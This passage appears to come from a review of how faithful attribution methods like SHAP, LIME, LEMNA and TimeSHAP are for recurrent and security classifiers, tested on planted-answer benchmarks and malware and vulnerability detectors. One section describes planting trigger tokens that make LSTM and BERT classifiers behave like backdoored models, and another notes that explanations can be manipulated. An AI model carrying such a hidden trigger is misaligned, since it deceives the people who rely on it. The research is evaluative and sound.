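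There is no reason to expect losses of 45% or 38% in a recurrent network, because it does not pick one column at each split and break ties between identical ones, as tree software does. Neighbouring events are also rarely exact copies, so the lemma on proxies is a more realistic guide for logs and machine code. Under that lemma, credit should spread to neighbouring steps in proportion to how well they predict the step that the detector uses.

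### When equally accurate models disagree

The detectors $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_2$ made identical decisions on real data for different reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a general result on this situation. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP value over many inputs, and define three properties:

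- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might have produced.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two possible models order some pair of features differently. Suppose one model gives $j$ a larger attribution than $k$, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that gives $k$ the larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer, along with about 300 supporting statements.

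The argument depends mostly on its assumption that retrained models can disagree, so the empirical question is how often they do. Caraker and colleagues argue that strongly correlated features make disagreement almost inevitable. If two features are interchangeable, small random differences in training decide which one a model relies on, and either order is equally likely. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their formula for the size of the effect in boosted trees is much less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that a model will use the favoured feature about five times as often as its partner, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

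Caraker and colleagues derive disagreement from symmetry, because exchanging the roles of two features in a model gives another possible model. This part of the argument does not carry over to time steps. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and reads the steps in order, so exchanging two steps does not generally give another network of the same kind. Retrained recurrent detectors may well disagree about neighbouring events, but that has to be measured.

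To remedy this, they recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models, which brings the share of reversed pairs below 1%, and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features predict malware, but not an auditor of one deployed detector, because the average may not describe any model in use. For that auditor, the theorem means that an explanation of the detector may no longer apply after an update, even if the detector's accuracy and nearly all its decisions are unchanged.

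Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured disagreement about individual decisions. The main study covers 24 datasets of tabular data and five models: four based on trees, plus logistic regression. It includes only inputs on which all five models made the same prediction. Each comparison takes two models and computes the rank correlation between their SHAP values, which is 1 if they order the features identically. In 35.4% of about 93,500 comparisons the correlation was below 0.5. A separate comparison added neural networks:

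| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear with neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural with tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana attributes most of the disagreement to the type of model, because trees, unlike linear models, can represent interactions. The evidence for this is mixed. In a controlled test, explanations from XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings use all rows and columns for every tree, so a new seed probably produced the same model. The main study also used different SHAP algorithms to explain trees and logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap between them. The neural network results are the most relevant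 to recurrent detectors. Networks of the same type gave substantially different explanations in about a third of comparisons, even though they were simple feed-forward networks trained on tabular data.

Attributions are much more reliable for some inputs than for others. Thackshanaramana defines an input's reliability score as the average rank correlation between attributions over all pairs of models, and tests it by computing the score from four models and comparing the result with a fifth. The fifth model's attributions agreed in 89.2% of cases when the score was above 0.7, but in only 34.1%, barely more than chance, when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same data, so an auditor would have to recalibrate them for a new setting.

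Computing the score requires several trained models, which an outside auditor of a proprietary detector seldom has. An explanation with a low score can still be correct for the model it explains. The new-device detector relies on $x_1$, even if another equally accurate detector relies on $x_2$. When the score is low, though, the auditor should not present the explanation as a fact about malware or fraud in general.

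### Grouping features, fixing the reference and narrowing the question

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by grouping features that depend on one another. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proposes clustering features by a measure of rank correlation and summing the Shapley values within each cluster. In the example with $m = 4$, the sum is 0.8 under both the conditional and the interventional definition, so the dilution disappears. The two definitions agree exactly whenever the players are whole groups that are independent of one another, because knowing one group then gives no information about the others. For a log, a natural group is the set of lines that one action always produces.

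The groups have to follow the actual dependence in the data. The usual categories of malware features would not work, because Mohseni and colleagues found strong correlations between them. Grouping also cannot show which member of a group the detector uses, and opposite contributions within a group can still cancel. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to groups, since they prove a version for several features at once.

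Under one of the four axioms in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), merging two redundant features into one should not change the explanation. The paper's test of this axiom deletes the duplicate's attribution instead of adding it to the original's, so conditional Shapley values fail even when the total for the pair is correct. The paper also proposes a score for LSTMs and GRUs that measures how smoothly explanations change from one time step to the next. Smoothness is a doubtful goal for a function-start detector, because its explanation ought to change abruptly when a function begins. A method that returned the same numbers for every input would also get a perfect score, so such scores can only supplement a test of faithfulness.

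Fixing the reference distribution helps if it matches the question. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) replaces SHAP's global background with one concentrated around the input, weighting each reference case by its closeness to that input. The Shapley axioms still hold, and the mixed inputs tend to stay nearer to real data. As in LIME, the weights depend on a bandwidth, and the auditor can try several bandwidths without new queries to the classifier. Narrow bandwidths make the estimates noisier where data are sparse. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes a related compromise by limiting interventions to the region that real data occupy.

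The impossibility proof relies on some of the background lying outside the neighbourhood in question, a condition that a local background can remove. The local background still has to be chosen carefully. If the reference payments are spread evenly from 800 to 1,000, the average of $c$ is 0.4 for detectors A, B and C, and all three receive an attribution of zero. If they are spread evenly from 800 to 900, A receives $+0.05$, B receives $-0.05$ and C receives 0. The attribution from this second background can be used to answer the customer's question about a slightly smaller payment, because the reference consists of slightly smaller payments. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, centred on such choices. For TimeSHAP, a report would need to include at least the background sequence, the definition of the players and any pruning.

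Some recent methods fall outside the theorem because they drop at least one of its axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) attributes decisions to tokens with a method designed to be neither complete nor linear, explicitly because of Bilodeau and colleagues' work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores whose meaning does not change when the same constant is added to all of them, so their sum carries no information. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, and builds its attributions up from very simple functions whose explanation is clear. Falling outside the theorem does not prove that a method answers questions about local behaviour correctly. LIME is also outside it, and it too failed to beat random guessing in many of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

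Narrowing the question is often the simplest way around these limits. The question "Does the detector rely on padding?" covers many inputs and many possible changes. An auditor can instead ask whether the score at 83 falls below 0.5 when these four no-ops are replaced with a different, equally valid four-byte padding instruction. Answering this takes two queries and no attribution method. The answer holds for one program and one replacement, and the auditor can extend it by repeating the test on other programs and with other kinds of padding.

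## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Bilodeau and colleagues did not determine how often attributions for recurrent networks are right in practice. This is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary trained network uses. If an attribution for the byte 83 highlights a byte that looks irrelevant, either the method has failed or the detector relies on that byte.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by creating data in which only certain elements determine the label, training a classifier on it, and checking whether the attribution picks out those elements. This is the cleanest test of faithfulness because it compares the attribution with a known answer, whereas in a deletion test researchers have to infer the answer from the classifier's response to masked inputs.

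### Planted answers and the other route

The classifier may solve the task in a way the experimenter did not intend. As Baer (2026) explains in *xaitimesynth*, these tests assume that if the planted pattern is the only information about the class and the classifier is accurate, then it probably relies on that pattern. The assumption fails if generating the data leaves an artefact that also indicates the class. Suppose an experimenter inserts a burst of failed logins into half of a set of artificial logs and labels those logs malicious. The insertion also makes them longer, so a recurrent network might learn to count steps instead. An attribution spread evenly over the log would then be correct, but it would count as wrong in the test.

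In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) checked what the classifier relied on before judging any attribution. They inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the others, a token counts only if a second one is present, or the order of two tokens determines the label. They added these examples to the original datasets, making each 20% larger, and trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer, on the combined data.

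The test texts all contained the planted tokens. The LSTMs trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.8% on them, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore gave no clue to the label, so the LSTMs trained on the mixed data must have used the tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. These classifiers resemble a detector with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger appears.

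Bastings and colleagues compared LIME with three families of gradient methods. Some of the most popular configurations gave poor results even for simple shortcuts, and details such as the choice of background value could greatly affect the results. They also showed why a known answer is needed, using a film review without any planted token. A gradient method ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important, LIME ranked it last, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not have told from these attributions whether it did.

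### Adding and subtracting two hidden numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, chose a task so simple that an LSTM with a single hidden unit can solve it. Each step of the sequence has two entries, one of which is always zero. Two steps carry a number in the first entry, and the network has to add or subtract those two. All other steps carry an irrelevant number in the second entry. For example:

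| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second entry | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The answer is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. In the subtraction task, a faithful attribution assigns 0.9 to step 2, −0.6 to step 4, and zero to the other steps.

For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The only model-agnostic method in the comparison was occlusion, which sets one step at a time to zero and records the change in the output. The researchers left out LIME and SHAP because both rely on sampling.

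The table gives the correlation between each attribution and the number it should track, followed by the share of the total attribution that fell on the two relevant steps. All figures are percentages. The correct correlations are both 100 for addition, and 100 and −100 for subtraction.

| Method | Addition: first, second | Share | Subtraction: first, second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
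| Gradient × input | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP-all | 100.0, 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP-half | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's state into a part due to the chosen step and a remainder. The four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation differ in how they divide credit when a gate multiplies a signal. LRP-all gives all the credit to the signal, LRP-half splits it equally, and LRP-prop and LRP-abs divide it according to the values of gate and signal. On subtraction, LRP-abs and LRP-prop did no better than an attribution spread evenly over 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two relevant ones.

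LRP-all's success supports its rule of giving all the credit for a product to the signal and none to the gate, which might otherwise look arbitrary. Arras and colleagues derive the rule for LSTMs by writing the product as $\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ drives the gate and $z_s$ the signal, and expanding it around the nearest point at which it is zero. The sigmoid is never zero, so that point has $z_s = 0$ and leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The gate's term in the expansion is proportional to the change in $z_g$, so it is zero and the signal gets all the credit.

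On subtraction, occlusion assigned three quarters of its attribution to steps that have no bearing on the answer, which is a worse result than the correlations alone indicate. Arras and colleagues think the probable cause is off-distribution input, since the networks had always seen two relevant numbers during training and occlusion removes one. Occlusion still works on addition because a network can add by keeping a running sum, whereas to subtract it must keep track of which number came first.

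The figures contradict the simplest version of this account, in which a network that has lost the first number treats the second as the first and returns it with a plus sign. Occlusion would then give the first number $(n_a - n_b) - n_b = n_a - 2n_b$, which has a correlation of only about 45% with $n_a$. The measured correlation was 99%, and occlusion got the second number wrong instead. A broader version is more plausible. Every step in the training data has one non-zero entry of at least 0.5 in size, so a step of two zeros never occurs. Masking even an irrelevant step therefore creates an input unlike any in the training data, which could explain why those steps received so much credit.

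The same paper shows how a deletion test can miss this failure. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film-review sentences and measured how far an LSTM's accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random removal scored 0 and one form of occlusion scored 100. Another form of occlusion scored 96, contextual decomposition 92, and gradient × input, which had passed the subtraction test, only 66. Occlusion does well here because, like the deletion test, it removes words and measures the effect. A good deletion score is therefore weaker evidence for a method that works by masking than for one that does not.

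### Two hand-built networks with the same answers

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tests attribution methods on LSTMs whose weights were set by hand. In one task, the network classifies strings of the letters a, b, c and d by whether they contain any of four ordered pairs (ab, bc, cd or dc), with or without other letters in between. Hao built two networks for this task, one that uses counters and one that simulates a finite-state automaton. Both classify every string correctly.

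For the string aacb, the answer is yes because an a comes before the b, and the c is irrelevant. Occlusion replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no letter. The counting network treats that vector as a missing letter, but in the automaton it erases the memory, so only the letters after the masked one count. Masking the c therefore leaves the automaton with only the b and changes its answer to no, which makes the c look important.

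One might hope that Shapley values avoid this by averaging over many combinations. They do not, as a short calculation shows. Let the score be 1 for yes and 0 for no. With zeros as the background, the counting network answers yes if the b and at least one a remain. The automaton answers yes only if the last three letters all remain. The attributions are:

| | a | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
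| Counting network, occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting network, Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Automaton, occlusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automaton, Shapley value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the automaton, the irrelevant c gets as much credit as the b. The networks agree on every real string, so their attributions differ only because they respond differently to a zero vector, which does not represent any letter. If we delete letters instead of zeroing them, every altered copy is a valid string, and any model-agnostic method must give both networks the same attribution. An attacker cannot send a zero vector, so the detector's response to one gives no information about how to evade the detector.

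Hao also ran a deletion test that avoids invalid inputs, repeatedly deleting the top-ranked letter from each of 100 random strings and recomputing the attribution until none of the four pairs remained. With a perfect ranking, 42.7% of the string must be deleted on average, and with a random one, 96.1%. Occlusion needed 61.8% for the counting network and 52.6% for the automaton. Integrated gradients came closest to the optimum for the counting network (47.5%) but was almost random for the automaton (94.9%). LRP showed the same contrast (64.3% and 96.0%). Only occlusion was clearly better than random on both, which is a point in favour of methods that do not depend on a network's internal design. However, Hao's hand-set weights keep gates either fully open or fully shut. Gradients almost vanish in those states, which puts gradient methods at a disadvantage.

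### Time series with many features

A log usually records several features at each step, and an attribution may highlight the right event but the wrong field. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested for this with 70 artificial datasets, which combined ten layouts with seven background processes. A typical example has 50 features over 50 steps. They added 1 to every value in a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block's position is fixed in some layouts and varies in others. In the hardest, fewer than 5% of cells are informative.

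Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, a variant of it with attention to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer, and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy. The ten attribution methods included four that need only queries to the model: occlusion, two related forms of masking, and sampled Shapley values. The researchers tested each method's ranking by masking the top-ranked cells and measuring how far accuracy fell. Because they knew the background process, they could fill those cells with fresh draws from it, so the altered series still resembled the training data. They also measured precision, the share of highlighted cells that were informative, and recall, the share of informative cells that a method highlighted, weighting both by the size of the attribution.

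For the LSTM, masking the cells that any method ranked highest lowered accuracy no more clearly than masking cells in random order. Across all architectures, methods tended to find the right time steps but highlight nearly every feature in them. The choice of architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method. In most cases, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy also had the lowest precision and recall, so a deletion test would have favoured the wrong methods.

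Ismail and colleagues trace the failure to the mixing of time and features. When they gave the same data to an ordinary convolutional network as an image, or to the TCN as a single long series, the attributions became much clearer. They leave the mathematical mechanism as an open question.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps before features. It masks each step in turn and adds up how much the whole attribution changes. For steps whose score exceeds a threshold, it then does the same for each feature. Each cell's final value is its step's score multiplied by its feature's score. For the TCN, applying this method to plain gradients raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was fixed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Both gains leave much of the error in place, and these figures do not cover the LSTM.

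The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it produces a new attribution for every masked copy. TimeSHAP used 32,000 queries per attribution on the bank's data. At that rate, 50 steps would take 1.6 million queries before the feature stage began.

This failure should matter less for machine code, where each step is a single byte, than for logs with many fields. It is also a reason to trust TimeSHAP's values for whole events more than its values for single cells, although Ismail and colleagues did not test TimeSHAP. Like their remedy, TimeSHAP's cell-level method selects events and features separately before combining them.

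### Deletion tests that work for only one class

Most real datasets have no planted answer, so researchers fall back on deletion tests. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that the result can depend heavily on which class the classifier predicts. They used four standard datasets, five attribution methods and two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime. Their degradation score compares masking the least relevant elements first with masking the most relevant first:

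$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the class after masking $i$ elements in the given order. A good ranking gives a positive score, and a random one gives about zero. For two classes, they subtract half the difference between the classes' average scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac12 \left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|.$$

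With equal numbers of examples from each class, this adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On FordA, a two-class dataset with 500 steps per series, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 with InceptionTime and zeros as the background, but an adjusted score of −0.001. It therefore scored about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other. In the same setting, integrated gradients had an average score of 0.173 and an adjusted score of 0.000.

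Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may associate the background value with one of the classes. Masking an input of that class then reinforces the prediction, however good the ranking is. Security classifiers seem especially prone to this, because a detector that looks for signs of an attack will probably classify a blank or average log as harmless. Masking parts of a malicious log can change the decision, but masking parts of a harmless log mostly leaves it unchanged. A deletion test may therefore support explanations of alerts but provide almost no evidence about explanations of why the detector classified a log as harmless.

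Baer, Grau and colleagues generated eight artificial datasets to compare deletion tests with a known answer (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025). Each series had 150 steps of noise with a pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, and the classes differed only in its height or its length. The study used the same two architectures, with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion as the attribution methods.

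Attributions matched the planted window better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but they did better on the deletion test for the other class in six of the eight. For example, when the classes differed in the height of a sine wave, occlusion on a ResNet had an agreement with the planted window of 0.31 for the low wave and 0.68 for the high one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its degradation scores, with zeros as the background, were 0.56 for the low wave and 0.23 for the high one. Across all datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

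The deletion test may still be right despite the disagreement. Baer and colleagues point out that a classifier may legitimately use only part of a planted window. To recognise a raised level, for example, it may need only the points where the level changes, and a measure that counts the whole window as the right answer would give a faithful attribution a low score. The networks' accuracy confirms that they found something useful in the data, but not which steps they used. An auditor should therefore report deletion results separately for each class and not treat either measure as a substitute for the other.

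Baer's xaitimesynth, a Python package released in March 2026, makes such experiments easier to repeat. It generates a background signal, adds a pattern for each class, records where the pattern lies, and scores attributions with eight measures, including the share of the total attribution that falls inside the pattern's window. The package provides no results of its own and does not depend on any deep-learning framework. A researcher could use it to test TimeSHAP or LEMNA on an LSTM, provided they also check that the LSTM has not learned an unintended difference between the classes.

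### Heartbeats and clinical guidelines

Medical guidelines offer a partial substitute for planted answers because they specify where a doctor should look. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (July 2026) applied this idea to electrocardiograms (ECGs) in *Beyond Local Inspection*. They trained one convolutional network for each of four heart conditions and applied 13 gradient-based attribution methods to the networks. They then averaged the attributions over many heartbeats and measured how much of the positive attribution fell in the region that the guidelines name.

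For ischaemia, reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, the correct region is the ST segment, a low stretch of the signal just after the main spike. One version of LRP placed only 4.6% of its attribution there, compared with 38.1% for a random attribution. A variant that uses the input's sign but not its size placed 63.8% there. For two conditions that doctors diagnose from the spike itself, the first version placed 97.0% and 93.9% in the correct region, so a test on those two alone would have made it look excellent. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random on at least one condition.

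Many of the methods tended to give higher attributions where the signal was higher. For integrated gradients, for example, the rank correlation between attribution and signal height averaged 0.69. This is partly built into such methods, because they multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's distance from a background.

The guidelines describe what a doctor uses, which may not be what the network uses. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility and not faithfulness. If a network diagnosed ischaemia from some feature of the spike, an attribution that revealed this would score badly. Still, both versions of LRP were applied to the same network, so the gap between 4.6% and 63.8% must come from the methods.

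The study excludes model-agnostic methods because masking produces off-distribution inputs, but part of its lesson also applies to them. If a detector's score is linear, the Shapley value of an element is its weight times its difference from its background value. In TimeSHAP, an event identical to the average event receives exactly zero credit, however the detector uses it. If an intruder keeps each action close to normal values, those steps would therefore tend to receive little credit, much as the ST segment did.

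### What the tests mean for model-agnostic methods in security

Few experiments have directly tested model-agnostic methods on recurrent networks, and most of those are old. Occlusion was tested in the arithmetic experiments, on Hao's networks and on the 70 datasets. Sampled Shapley values were tested only on the 70 datasets, and LIME was tested in the shortcut experiments of Bastings and colleagues. None of these experiments included LEMNA or TimeSHAP. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used only convolutional networks.

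The results nevertheless point to a common weakness in the choice of what replaces a masked step. Occlusion worked on addition, where the networks handled a missing number correctly, and on Hao's counting network, where zeros acted as a missing letter. It failed when a zero vector had some other effect. LIME, LEMNA and TimeSHAP mask many steps at once, so they depend at least as much on the replacement. The 70 datasets do not show whether realistic replacements would solve the problem, because Ismail and colleagues used fresh draws only to test the rankings, while occlusion still filled masked cells with a chosen background value to compute its attributions.

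The subtraction test would take little compute and would start to fill the gap. A sequence of 13 steps has only 8,192 coalitions, so a researcher can compute exact Shapley values and rule out sampling error. If TimeSHAP failed, the test would be worth repeating with a different background, such as a typical irrelevant step instead of an average one.

Arras and colleagues call their task a "necessary (though not sufficient)" requirement for trusting a method in more complex settings. Passing is necessary because there is little basis for trusting a method on a detector with thousands of hidden units if it gives most of the credit to irrelevant numbers in a network with one. Passing is not sufficient because the result applies to a particular combination of network, background and pattern. The same method scored 97.0% and 4.6% on different heart conditions, and the same ranking procedure worked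 for one class of FordA but not the other.

Nobody in these experiments tries to hide the planted pattern, but an attacker can spread an intrusion over hundreds of events, surround it with harmless-looking ones, or use a trigger made of ordinary bytes. A more demanding test would plant patterns like these in a copy of the detector, using the approach of Bastings and colleagues, and confirm that the copy uses them before computing any attribution. A developer can do this, but an outside auditor without the training data can only test a similar network, and the result may not apply to the detector itself.

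## Measured comparisons on malware, binary code and vulnerability classifiers

None of the experiments with planted answers included LEMNA, so the evidence on its reliability comes from deletion tests and similar measures on security classifiers. In the two main comparisons, Guo and colleagues found LEMNA far more faithful than LIME, but Warnecke and colleagues got better deletion results from LIME on all four systems they tested. Their results conflict even on a task that both groups studied, detecting malicious PDF files from the same 135 features.

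### LEMNA's own tests

Guo and colleagues trained four function-start detectors, one for each optimisation level of the GCC compiler, and a feed-forward network that classified PDF malware with 98.6% accuracy. They compared LEMNA with LIME and with a random choice of features, using 500 altered copies of each input for both LEMNA and LIME. They also tried SHAP, but report only that it was very slow and did worse than LIME.

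The first measure was fit error, the difference between the classifier's score for each test input and the prediction of a surrogate fitted for that input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root mean square error was between 0.010 and 0.026 for LEMNA and between 0.118 and 0.178 for LIME. Depending on the classifier, LEMNA's error was 4 to 17 times smaller.

Three further tests checked the selected features by measuring how often the classifier gave an altered input the same label as the original. The results below are for LEMNA's top 25 bytes on the detector for unoptimised code.

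| Test | Altered input | Better if | Share with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The original, with the selected bytes nullified | Low | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | An input of the opposite class, with the selected bytes copied into it | High | 93.9% |
| Synthetic | The selected bytes, with random values everywhere else | High | 98.0% |

With five selected features, 85% to 90% of the synthetic inputs received the original label. LEMNA outperformed LIME and random selection in all three tests. On the PDF network, copying LEMNA's top five features into a file of the other class changed that file's label in 75% of cases, while LIME did no better than random selection.

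These results support LEMNA only as a whole. The published sensitivity checks cover mixtures of four and six components but not a single component, which would remove the mixture. It is therefore unclear whether the mixture, the fused lasso or some other difference from LIME produced the improvement.

### Weaknesses in those tests

Guo and colleagues measured fit error only at the input being explained, but an attribution has to describe what happens when that input changes. If the classifier scores the input 0.99, a surrogate that predicts 0.99 for every altered copy has no fit error, but it gives no information about which bytes matter. KernelSHAP would also have zero fit error by construction, because it forces its terms to add up to the classifier's score at the input, yet Guo and colleagues found SHAP worse than LIME.

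LEMNA also benefits from explaining each input with the best-fitting of its six regressions. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported prediction came from that regression or from the weighted average of all six. In the first case, the low error partly reflects the selection. In the second, the error is that of a function LEMNA does not use for its explanation.

The deduction test nullifies features, which is also how LEMNA and LIME make the altered copies of an input that they learn from. The test compares the two fairly, but a good result shows only that a method can predict how the detector responds to masking. Occlusion did well in the deletion test of Arras and colleagues on film reviews, although it had failed their subtraction task. The augmentation and synthetic tests help by filling the gaps with other values, but no compiler would produce an input with five meaningful bytes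 among 195 random ones.

Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat on a function-start detector. In a sequence of 200 bytes, five randomly chosen bytes are all more than ten positions from a given byte about 57% of the time. A harder baseline would select the five bytes closest to the suspected function start. In most of the published examples, the important bytes are within a few positions of the function start, so this rule might do nearly as well as LEMNA without any explanation method.

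### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published security systems and used them to compare LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP with three white-box methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. Only VulDeePecker is recurrent. It searches C and C++ code for vulnerabilities with an LSTM that reads 50-token snippets, and the rebuilt version found 80% of the vulnerable snippets in its test data. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ are feed-forward networks that detect Android malware and malicious PDF files, respectively. DAMD is a convolutional network that reads the bytecode of whole Android apps.

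The comparison used six criteria. Two general criteria measure how far the class score falls when the top-ranked features are removed and how few features the explanation marks as relevant. The other four, which matter particularly in security, are whether a method returns a usable explanation for every input, whether repeated runs agree, how long the method takes, and whether it resists manipulation. Warnecke and colleagues rate all six methods as weak against manipulation, because a party who expects the audit can make explanations misleading.

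For VulDeePecker, four of the criteria gave these figures:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity area (higher is sparser) | Top-10 overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.00076 |
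| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |

The deletion area summarises the score that remains as top-ranked tokens are progressively removed. LIME and integrated gradients were nearly tied, so the white-box methods had no clear advantage in faithfulness on the only recurrent system.

A deterministic explanation need not be faithful. Ranking tokens alphabetically, for example, would give a perfect overlap of 1 between runs. Plain gradients also returned the same ten tokens in every run, but removing those tokens changed the score about as little as removing SHAP's.

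The overlaps of 0.42 to 0.45 mean that two runs of a model-agnostic method typically share about four of their top ten tokens. Two random selections of ten from 50 tokens would share two on average. Warnecke and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the locality assumption. The assumption probably does fail to some extent, because with 500 copies and 50 tokens, regressions on an exactly linear classifier would give nearly the same coefficients every time. But the overlap might improve with more copies, since each run would then average over more of the classifier's non-linear behaviour.

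The sparsity area is easier to interpret after a small calculation. Warnecke and colleagues scaled each explanation so that relevance values lie between −1 and 1, and measured what share of the values falls within a distance $r$ of zero. If $R$ is a randomly chosen relevance value, the area is

$$\int_0^1 P(|R| \le r)\, dr = 1 - \mathbb{E}|R|.$$

The average token had a relevance of 0.58 under LEMNA, 0.26 under LIME and 0.16 under integrated gradients, out of a maximum of 1. An analyst would find it hard to tell from LEMNA's output which tokens to inspect. For one malicious Android app in the DAMD data, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a relevance above 0.2, while LRP gave only 14 a relevance that high.

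Besides relying on zero vectors as the background, the deletion test had no random ranking for comparison, so the figure of 0.869 alone is not enough to tell whether SHAP's ranking contained any information. The run times exclude the time needed to create and classify the copies, so they understate how long the model-agnostic methods take.

### Empty explanations for harmless inputs

Explanation methods that fit a regression to altered copies of an input need the classifier's scores to vary across those copies. Warnecke and colleagues counted the inputs for which the classifier assigned at least 5% of the copies (25 out of 500) to the other class. For Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps met this threshold, but only 31% of harmless ones did. The paper's appendix gives 24.2% in one place and 32.6% in another, but by all three figures most harmless apps fell short. In one example, SHAP gave every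 feature of a harmless app a value of zero.

This happens because a few suspicious features make an app look malicious, and masking can remove those features but cannot add them.

SHAP's zeros may be correct. Shapley values divide up the difference between the detector's score for the app and its score for a fully masked app. If the detector is equally confident that both are harmless, there is no difference to divide, and more sampling would not change that. An auditor who wants to know why the detector did not raise an alarm could use malicious apps as the background instead. The altered copies of the app would then contain suspicious features, and the attribution would show which of the app's own features keep the score lower.

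The recurrent system, VulDeePecker, was much less affected, with 90.5% of the harmless snippets and 99.8% of the vulnerable ones passing the 5% threshold. Warnecke and colleagues advise against using masking methods in security unless an analyst has another way to handle missing explanations. This restriction matters less for an auditor who reviews alerts than for one who investigates attacks that the detector misclassified as harmless.

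### Why the two studies disagree about LEMNA and LIME

Differences between the tasks could explain part of the disagreement about sequences. A function start depends on short runs of neighbouring bytes, which the fused lasso favours. The tokens VulDeePecker uses may be scattered across a snippet, with brackets and semicolons between them.

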